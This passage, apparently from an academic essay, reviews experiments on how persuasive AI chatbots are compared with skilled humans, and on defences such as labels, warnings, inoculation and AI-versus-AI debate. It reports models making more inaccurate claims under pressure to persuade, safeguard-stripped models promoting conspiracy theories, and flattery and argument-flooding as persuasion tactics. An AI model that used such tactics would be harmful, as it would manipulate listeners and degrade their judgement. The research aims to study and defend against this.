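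The sensible demand is for an equal opportunity to influence people. If every argument had to win equally many converts, there would be no point in having a better one. If the treaty's opponents can reach the same 50 million people on similar terms and more listeners side with the treaty, its supporters have earned their extra influence. That influence is unearned if only their side can afford the software or is allowed to use it, even if everything they say is true. How far a government may go to equalize these opportunities is a separate question, which courts have disagreed about in campaign-finance cases.

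The citizen who opposed the treaty and had no comparable chance to make his case has a complaint, even if the software never contacted him. A listener whom version B persuaded with good reasons has little to object to as a listener. Benn and Lazar would call the citizen's objection structural and say that no individual has a free-standing claim to a different distribution of power. Christiano holds that each person has a right to take part in collective decisions as an equal, and that unequal opportunities to make one's case set back that right. If he is correct, unequal reach wrongs particular people, though not by manipulating them, and the separate-wrong claim is true of scale whenever the opportunities are unequal enough.

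Christiano's remedies don't restrict what honest persuaders say. He suggests requiring platforms to show people a range of opinion, improving schools in poorer neighbourhoods, giving workers more say at work so that they pick up political knowledge there, and issuing vouchers that citizens could spend only on associations that speak for them. More simply, the treaty campaign could help its opponents get the same software at the same price. That would deal with most of the inequality between the two sides, but the supplier could still refuse to let its model argue against the treaty.

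## Experiments comparing AI persuaders with skilled people

In Version C of the treaty campaign, the AI is far more skilled than the human advocate. Only experiments can show whether real systems have such an advantage and what it consists of. The most thorough so far are reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, which means they committed to a plan before collecting any data.

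### The contest

In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then paired them with a human or an AI persuader without telling them which. The two took turns typing, and the listener could leave at any time after the second exchange. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. After the conversation, the listener rated the proposal again.

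People's ratings drift a little even when nobody is trying to change them, and a pleasant chat might put someone in an agreeable mood. To account for both effects, a control group talked to ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The results below are the shift beyond that group's, in percentage points (pp).

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 pp |
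| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead; typically had about 10,000 career conversations behind them | 6.9 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Came top in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen themselves | 8.3 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp |
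| AI | 6 models | An instruction to argue by providing information | 13.9 pp |

The AI figure comes from the first two experiments. Pooling all three lowers it to about 12.9 percentage points, still 4.6 points above the figure for the uncoached debaters.

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. In most groups, the best persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. Even so, nobody in the first two experiments matched the AI when the researchers estimated each person's effect separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater.

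The AI also converted more opponents. Of the listeners who started out against a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. In the treaty example, the AI persuades twice as many listeners as the human-level persuader. That ratio now looks roughly right, although both rates are much higher among people paid to take part. But about half of the opponents were not persuaded, so these systems are far from irresistible.

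The AI's lead over people was only slightly smaller with listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 percentage points) than with those who knew less (7.0 points).

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had gone well, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness didn't improve by more than chance could explain.

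Hackenburg and colleagues found a much bigger effect when they limited the AI to human length and speed. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, and it tied with the coached debaters. The slowed conversations had about as many exchanges as the full-speed ones, so the AI had not lost its listeners' attention.

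The slowed AI is close to the persuader in version B, software that argues about as well as a good human advocate. The full-speed AI persuades better mainly because it can produce more text in the time available.

The researchers think the extra text matters because it contains more factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 adds about as much persuasive effect as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings by about 12 points each for the strength of its arguments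 and for how much people felt they had learned, but only about half as much for being enjoyable or understanding.

The handicap made the AI's messages shorter, later and less informative all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain how persuasive each side was. The coached debaters' 54 per cent increase amounted to only 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they made four or five per conversation. The slowed AI needed more than twice as many to do equally well, so the debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim.

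The human persuaders were also typing. Fifty-four words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, perhaps a quarter of the speed of ordinary speech. The website blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and it didn't let persuaders start a reply while the listener was still writing. A campaign worker who could paste prepared paragraphs could close some of the gap.

### Earlier trials and the number of facts

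The instruction to argue with information came from an earlier and larger project. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. They tried several instructions, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

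The same study tested whether the AI was more persuasive when it had information about the listener. Giving the models the listener's initial opinion and reasons for it, or training them on personal details such as age and party, never added more than 1 percentage point. Insight into a particular person therefore does not seem to explain these systems' advantage. This matters for the philosophical argument because several accounts of manipulation depend on such insight, and under those accounts an AI with an unusual amount of it would be a worry.

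The throughput explanation also makes sense of older studies that found AI and people equally persuasive. Bocconi University describes an experiment, published in March 2025, in which nearly 26,000 Americans read messages of about 200 words. Messages by AI moved opinions by 5.77 percentage points, about as much as messages by people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies available by May 2025 and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Many of the comparisons used single messages, and all used models that are now old. Writing quickly is no advantage when everyone is limited to 200 words and has unlimited time. AI and people are no longer equally persuasive in live text conversation. In the 2025 levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent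 more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

One recent trial fits the explanation less well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that talking to an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 pp, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 pp. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the video lasted a minute at most. But the trial also reused the instruction to persuade with information, which made hardly any difference to Claude Sonnet 4's effect and lowered GPT-4.1's from about 17 pp to 13 pp. So asking a model for more information doesn't always make it more persuasive. The effect may depend on how well the model chooses and explains its facts.

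### Accurate and inaccurate claims

If factual claims are what persuade people, it matters whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the claims in their study's conversations, and asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this impression and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot as strongly as accurate claims were, and with changes of opinion about as strongly.

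The result shows that we can't rely on listeners' vigilance to keep a persuader honest, but not that the listeners were foolish. Suppose a persuader says that the average patient waits 14 weeks for an operation, when the true figure is 11. Nothing in the sentence shows that the figure is wrong, and a listener in the middle of a conversation with no reference book can only decide whether to trust the speaker.

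Pressure to persuade seems to make AI systems less honest. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate, but this figure tended to fall when they made the AI more persuasive. Only 62 per cent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was told to argue with information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. About 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average, in the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers predicted would persuade best.

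However, false claims don't appear to make an argument more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors probably occur because a system that has to come up with dozens of facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

Whether honesty makes a persuader less effective seems to depend on the case being argued. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

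| AI and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | Belief rose 13.6 points | Belief fell 12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | Rose 11.9 | Fell 12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | Rose 4.6 | Fell 11.0 |

Instructing the AI to be accurate reduced its power to mislead by about two-thirds and had no clear effect on its power to correct. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the AI gathered accurate facts about the theory and ended up arguing against it. Even when it argued for the theory, it was about a third less effective than without the instruction.

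The earlier probability example showed that a persuader is a useful guide only if she finds true claims easier to argue for than false ones. Without the instruction, this AI was about equally good at arguing for both, but the instruction brought it much closer to being a useful guide. This suggests that the treaty campaign loses little persuasive power by making only true statements, provided the case for the treaty is sound. The inference is tentative because a treaty isn't true or false in the way a conspiracy theory is.

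Accuracy didn't entirely remove the problem. The remaining 4.6 points came largely from true statements arranged to give a false impression, much as Daphne persuaded Charles that a closed shop was open. Developers also may not build in such restraint. Costello and colleagues tested four newer models without the instruction. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, but the other three raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

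*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money by steering quiz-takers to a particular answer. The quiz-takers earned money by being right. Claude's success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than the human persuaders' when the answer was correct and about 10 points higher when it was wrong. Correct answers left less room for a lead, since the human persuaders already succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Even so, Claude's advantage was larger where successful persuasion harmed the quiz-takers.

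### Whether more facts, faster, is the same technique

The argument about the four versions of the campaign assumed that the AI uses the same technique as the volunteer. The experiments make that assumption more plausible in one way and less plausible in another.

Like the debaters, the AI stated facts and drew a conclusion from them. When the researchers took away its extra speed and length, they found no remaining superhuman advantage. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that test, giving a listener 37 true and relevant facts instead of five is still persuasion, because it only gives them more to inspect. Likewise, a barrister does not become manipulative by hiring a faster assistant and bringing more evidence to court.

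The critic's best reply is that inspecting reasons takes time. The AI makes 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, and the listener also has to read nearly 2,000 words and type his replies. The coached debater makes only four or five claims, which gives the listener about three minutes for each. He can scroll back through the AI's messages or stop to look something up, but the pace of the conversation discourages it. Whether listeners raise fewer objections under this pressure is a separate experimental question.

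Which side is right depends on why extra claims persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible explanations but say their data can't distinguish between them.

Each claim may make the case slightly stronger. If so, the AI is giving reasons in the ordinary way and the listener is responding to them.

Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. The AI is still giving reasons, but it gets some of the benefits of tailoring without knowing anything about the listener. A man who would be moved only by the treaty's effect on electricity prices will probably hear about it from the AI but may well not from the volunteer.

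The third, less innocent explanation is that listeners may treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This shortcut is sensible with people, since anyone who can recall 37 facts has probably studied the subject, but it is a poor one with an AI that could have produced 37 facts for the other side. El-Sayed and colleagues count an output as manipulative if it exploits mental shortcuts in a way likely to degrade someone's decisions, so an AI that relied on this shortcut could be manipulative by their definition even if everything it said was true.

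An experiment could help decide between these explanations by giving one group of listeners 37 strong claims and another group five strong claims and 32 trivial ones. If both groups change their minds equally, listeners are probably counting arguments instead of weighing them. Spreading the same 37 strong claims over an hour would show whether the pace matters.

If the third explanation is right, the mechanism-only view would survive. A human who pasted in 37 claims would exploit the same shortcut, and debaters already call making more points than an opponent can answer a "Gish gallop". The fault would lie in how the technique works, regardless of the user's skill. The critic could still say that people have been relaxed about fact-giving partly because no canvasser could do this to them in a private conversation on any subject. That is a fair defence of premise 3, that the technique is acceptable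 only while the persuader's abilities are limited. It doesn't establish premise 5, that the technique becomes manipulative as soon as those limits disappear, because under either of the other explanations the AI would still be giving reasons.

Nobody yet knows whether a full-speed AI persuades by giving reasons or by seeming to have many of them. A campaign that runs the AI at full speed just because it scores better is therefore open to Klenk's charge that it is careless about whether its method shows listeners any reasons. The campaign could easily reduce this risk by slowing the AI down, which would lower its score by about 4 percentage points but still leave it as good a persuader as a coached champion.

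### Donations and petitions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI persuaded more people to give and also got larger gifts from those who gave.

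In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that we may learn little about real giving from donations of less than a pound. The canvassers usually have to persuade people to give their own money, which is harder than persuading them to donate part of a bonus they have just received.

It is also unclear whether a large number of facts explains this result. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people in the UK to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two studies, a conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies, and supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points,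 compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the strategies.

Part of the reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. Supporters need a push more than they need more facts, and some ways of pushing are harder to defend than giving facts. One of the eight strategies, commitment escalation, gets a person to agree to a small request so that a bigger one is harder to refuse.

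In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but listeners still rated it much higher than the canvassers for commitment escalation and for helping them plan how to act. The listeners may only have been expressing a general sense of having been convinced. Even so, the defence that the AI just gives people more facts is better supported for opinions than for actions, and a treaty campaign needs both, because its supporters also have to turn out and vote.

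### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their listeners to rate the policy proposals again, and 2,782 did so. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp straight after the conversation to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. Listeners in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

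The rate at which the effects faded is weak evidence about how the AI persuades. Psychologists have found that people tend to abandon an opinion sooner if they adopted it without much thought. If the AI had overwhelmed its listeners and the debaters had made theirs think, the AI's effect should have faded faster. Instead, the AI kept about 14 per cent of its original effect and the human persuaders about 5 per cent. That counts slightly against the idea that listeners were just impressed by the number of claims, but the margins of error are wide enough that the human persuaders could have kept as much as a quarter of their effect.

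Fading also limits the damage a misleading conversation can do, unless the listener has to act soon. A campaign that talks to voters in the week before a referendum gets nearly the full benefit, and voters who later return to their old opinion can't take back their votes.

### How far the results reach

The listeners in the 2026 contest were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour, and many took part several times. Outside an experiment, a persuader must first get people to talk. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one American campaign targeted with a chatbot replied to it. In a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a single open attempt at persuasion moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert attempts.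 Linch concludes that AI's overall persuasive ability in the world lies somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional. This judgement covers a broad set of abilities, including building relationships and holding public attention, so it is compatible with AI being better than champions at a 14-minute chat.

The persuaders and listeners were also strangers. Neither the debaters nor the AI had the trust that a friend or family doctor has, so the AI might not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows.

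The restriction to text may matter even more, because it limits how much people can say, which seems to decide the contest. At an ordinary speaking pace, the AI's 1,900 words would take nearly 13 minutes to say aloud, leaving the listener almost no time to speak. A debater could say about four times as much as she could type. If the AI leads because it produces words faster, its lead should shrink on the telephone. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial in which AI callers discussed politics with 4,300 American adults. Whether the voice sounded male or female made no meaningful difference, but testing the prediction would require human callers as well.

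Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, and these may include more facts in their arguments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial mainly about telling listeners that a chatbot means to persuade them, reused the 2025 study's instruction to argue with information. Its chatbot made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times the 2025 average, probably because the model was newer. But more claims may not add much persuasion. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 pp. If the pattern is logarithmic, gaining another 4 pp would take a total of roughly 110 claims, which would give the listener less than eight seconds for each in a 14-minute conversation.

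## Experiments on whether listeners can still argue back

An AI arguing at full speed gives its listener about 23 seconds for each claim. If that is too little time to think of objections, the AI wins partly by preventing the listener from judging its case, even when every claim is true. Psychologists call thinking of objections counter-arguing, and they have studied what happens when something interferes with it since the 1960s.

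Most counter-arguing is silent, so the standard way to measure it is thought-listing. People hear or read a message, then spend a few minutes writing down whatever went through their minds, one thought per line. The participants or independent judges then mark each thought as favourable to the message, opposed to it or neutral. Someone who has just heard the case for the treaty might write "inspections worked for chemical weapons" (favourable), "China will never sign" (opposed) and "I need to buy milk" (neutral). The number of opposed thoughts measures how much the person argued back. The method is imperfect because people forget some thoughts and may invent others to justify an opinion they have just given.

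### The distraction experiment

The psychologists Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock used thought-listing in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). They played students recorded messages about tuition fees at their university. Some students heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones that were easy to rebut. While listening, the students noted where on a screen an X appeared, and the researchers varied how often it appeared.

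Distraction made the weak message more persuasive and the strong message less so, apparently because it interrupted the students' thinking. In their thought lists, distracted students who heard weak arguments wrote down fewer objections, and those who heard strong arguments wrote down fewer favourable thoughts.

*The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, found that distraction did not increase persuasion when the topic was a cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that people have hardly ever heard anyone challenge it. This fits the same explanation, because people with no objections ready have none for distraction to interrupt. Many listeners may be in this position about an AI treaty. A listener who has never thought about verification will raise no objection to the inspection scheme,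 however slowly the AI talks.

The 1976 result suggests a test for AI persuaders. Researchers could prepare strong and weak arguments for the same policy, and have an AI deliver each set both slowly and at full speed. If speed and volume help the weak arguments more, they work by blocking assessment. If they help the strong arguments at least as much, they probably work by informing people. Suppose the slow AI shifts opinions by 10 pp with strong arguments and 4 pp with weak ones. The full-speed results might then look like one of these:

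| What speed and volume do | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block assessment | 9 pp | 8 pp | 1 pp |
| Inform the listener | 15 pp | 5 pp | 10 pp |
| Make the case look bigger | 14 pp | 8 pp | 6 pp |

The important result is whether the gap is smaller or larger than the slow AI's 6 pp. Equal gains, as in the last row, would be hard to interpret, because they could come from informing listeners or from listeners merely counting arguments. Petty and his colleagues used "strong" for arguments that people find convincing when they think carefully, and such arguments can still be false.

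No study of AI persuaders published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied pace and argument strength together. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed and shortened the AI's messages without varying the quality of its arguments. They suspect that the AI's long, rapid messages gave listeners less chance to counter-argue, but their experiment could not test this. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls for experiments that vary how carefully listeners process what an AI tells them.

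In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) came closest to testing whether listeners can still argue back. They had GPT-4 argue with Americans about conspiracy theories they believed, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When told to be brief, the AI wrote 588 words instead of 1,226 and made 18 claims instead of 26, but belief still fell by 13.8 points. When the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

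This is evidence against the view that AI persuades mainly by swamping people. But the experiment didn't combine the two changes, so we don't know whether a large volume of words would make up for a weak case. It also couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. If claims add persuasion at the rate in Hackenburg and colleagues' data, going from 26 claims to 18 should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, far too little to detect. A second experiment, with GPT-5.2, provides stronger evidence. A single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a whole conversation, even though a single message can't wear people down and they can read it at their own pace.

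Another way to look for overload is to track opinions during the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose opinions they grouped, 44 barely changed their views. The other 40 shifted a lot early on and then partly reverted. If each message had left them less able to object than the one before, their opinions should have kept shifting in the same direction. Perhaps they had begun to think of objections, although being asked for an opinion every couple of minutes may have prompted them to.

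### Labels and warnings

The simplest proposed defence is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. The labels didn't change how accurate readers thought the messages were either, even though about nine in ten believed the labels.

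Labels also failed to reduce persuasion in live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a trial with 1,500 British adults, a chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. At least 98 per cent of people knew they were talking to an AI even without a label, so the label added little information. It had no meaningful effect on how warmly they felt towards the chatbot, so it neither helped them object nor lowered their trust. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites other research in which disclosing AI authorship did reduce trust, but trusting a source less does not necessarily make a reader better at finding the flaw in its argument.

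A third group in the British trial saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it not to admit that it was trying to persuade. The shift in opinion halved, to 6.3 points. People in this group also reported about half a point more counter-arguing on a seven-point scale, which covered looking for flaws, arguing back in their heads and thinking of contrary information. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no card, so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

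This is the best evidence that a warning can revive objections, but it isn't conclusive. The card made people rate the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, so some of the resistance may have been dislike. People also answered the questions about counter-arguing after giving their final opinion, and those who hadn't changed their minds may have liked to think they had argued back. The treaty campaign announces its aim at the start, so it would probably persuade fewer people than a chatbot that hides its purpose.

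A vaguer warning may work nearly as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that developers and users can prompt AI systems to persuade, and that such systems may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable further effect. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which chance could explain, so the warning did not work by making people distrust AI in general.

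The warning may still have made people more stubborn in that particular conversation. The experiments used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they could not show whether people had rejected only the bad arguments or discounted all of them. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, and belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the usual 10.9. Perhaps people who expect persuasion look for flaws and find fewer of them in a good argument. That would be a gain in judgement, but the warnings, topics and AI models all differed between these experiments. Giving the same warning before an AI argues for true claims and for false ones would settle whether it improves people's judgement or only makes them more stubborn.

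Warning people about a persuader's skill can backfire. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, point out that people who expect a highly persuasive appeal sometimes move towards it before they hear it, because giving way early hurts their self-esteem less than being talked round. A notice saying "this system out-argues champion debaters" might therefore move some listeners towards the system's position before it presents any arguments.

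### Practice and time to think

Inoculation is more useful to listeners than suspicion. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines (*From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, 2026). People meet a weakened argument against something they believe, often together with a rebuttal, and this prepares them to resist a stronger attack later. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation works in many settings and gives some protection against arguments the training never mentioned. The British Columbia thesis concluded that counter-arguing was an important part of the effect.

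So inoculation probably restores the ability to object, but it doesn't help a listener judge which objections are sound. McGuire's early experiments protected truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, so resistance to attacks on them was harmless. Someone inoculated against the case for the treaty will resist that case whether or not the treaty is a good idea.

No trial seems to have tested inoculation against a persuasive AI, and the best-known version might not work against one. In a field experiment, researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about manipulative techniques such as emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. An AI that persuades by listing facts needn't use any of these. People who had watched the videos might look for the techniques, find none and become less wary.

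People may learn to resist persuasion through experience, without any training. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* found that people who had resisted a deceptive AI complied much less with it afterwards. The same pattern did not appear with human persuaders, as it should have if those people had simply been harder to persuade all along.

If pace is what stops people objecting, the obvious remedy is a pause. In later research, distraction changed how much the strength of a message's arguments mattered, but not when people had extra time to think about the message. Nobody seems to have tested a pause by itself with an AI persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed AI also made far fewer claims, so its results don't isolate the effect of a pause. A pause wouldn't lower trust, because it gives people no reason to doubt the persuader's honesty.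 But it will help only people who know enough to use the time or who can look things up.

### Vigilance and cheap cues

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, with several colleagues, argue on evolutionary grounds in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people are much less gullible than psychologists used to think. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and people would stop listening. Human communication has survived, so listeners must have ways of protecting themselves. They check what a speaker says against what they already believe, and they keep track of who has proved competent and honest.

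In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier adds that interfering with these checks should make people more stubborn. Accepting a surprising claim takes effort, and people who can't make that effort fall back on their existing opinions. On this view, a listener overwhelmed by an AI's claims will mostly ignore them. The distraction experiment fits half of this prediction, since distracted students resisted the strong message more but also gave in more to the weak one.

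The harder problem for vigilance is that many of the signs people use to judge a speaker are no longer reliable. Length, fluency and detail suggest that a human speaker knows the subject, but an AI can produce them, like a long list of facts, with almost no effort for either side of an argument. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* found that AI messages were longer and more complex than human ones, and links their persuasiveness to people's habit of taking confidence for competence.

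In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested vigilance directly. They gave people difficult reasoning questions and let them discuss five with an AI, for up to five minutes each. For some participants the AI always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for a wrong one.

| | AI that was always right | AI that was always wrong |
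|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | Followed 67% of the time | Followed 21% of the time |
| Participants got no feedback | Followed 38% of the time | Followed 48% of the time |

People quickly stopped trusting the AI that misled them when they got feedback, but without feedback they could not tell it apart from the other AI. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. True answers were easier to argue for only when the AI contradicted or confirmed something participants already felt very sure about.

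Mercier and Sperber could fairly reply that the researchers had chosen questions most people find baffling, so listeners had little knowledge to use in judging the arguments. People are also not credulous about everything. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 persuaded people less when it appealed to authority, and the same was true in a separate set of 750 debates. The results suggest that people can still be vigilant when they have something to check claims against, either their own knowledge or a record of past mistakes. In a political campaign, listeners usually have neither. The treaty's supporters and opponents disagree about what would happen over decades, and nobody will tell the listener at the end of the conversation whether his answer was right. He also can't rely on noticing errors during the conversation, since listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly missed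 them.

### An equally capable opponent

If the listener can't produce good objections, another AI might produce them for him. Researchers have studied this arrangement, called debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about little-known science and technology. Each copy made three contributions of up to 100 words. The share of human judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. When a single AI argued for one answer and judges could question it, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain.

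The opponent therefore seems to help judges in a way that a chance to ask questions does not. It also appears to help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because a general loss of trust would not have made more of them right. After debates, judges who felt very sure of their answers were right more often than the rest. Still, an accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing. Combining the votes of several judges, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent, but letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve it.

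Letting a weaker AI assistant decide is a less dependable solution. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after a debate, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 85 to 79.

Two superhuman advocates arguing opposite sides would fix much of what goes wrong when a listener hears only one. Suppose the AI arguing for the treaty describes the inspection of large data centres and leaves out the small secret ones. An equally skilled opponent would bring them up. The listener would then only have to judge the objection, which is easier than thinking of it. Fluency, detail and stamina would also no longer mislead him, because both sides would have them equally.

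How much the listener gains from hearing both sides depends on whether the truth is easier to defend. Supporters of debate expect a lie to be easier to refute than to tell convincingly, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports findings consistent with this. If they are right, the listener can learn something by comparing the two cases, even when either one alone would have convinced him. Otherwise he is in the position of the young Scott Alexander, who found each new rebuttal convincing.

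Giving both sides the same model also doesn't by itself make the contest equal. The same study found that AI systems argue better for positions they already favour, so a model that leans towards the treaty will give the treaty's opponents a weaker advocate. A single supplier could create such a lean on purpose. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had an advantage. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both sides write at the same time.

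Adding an opposing AI at full speed could also make matters worse if volume prevents people from assessing a case. Two full-speed AIs would make about 74 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every 11 seconds. The debates that helped people were short, with at most 600 words from both sides together.

Equally matched advocates can also make a lopsided question look evenly balanced, as the petition against climate science did when it cancelled out the effect of the figure for expert agreement. Some objections depend on the listener's job, family or values, so neither AI will raise them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a better format for these objections, in which the judge could question either debater and ask for clarification.

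Pitting equally skilled advocates against each other does not narrow the gap in skill between them and the listener. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, and two rivals competing for the same person's vote would both have a reason to use it. Each could point out the other's flattery, but doing so can also flatter the listener, as in "you're too sharp to fall for that."

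## Observed effects of persuasion on large populations

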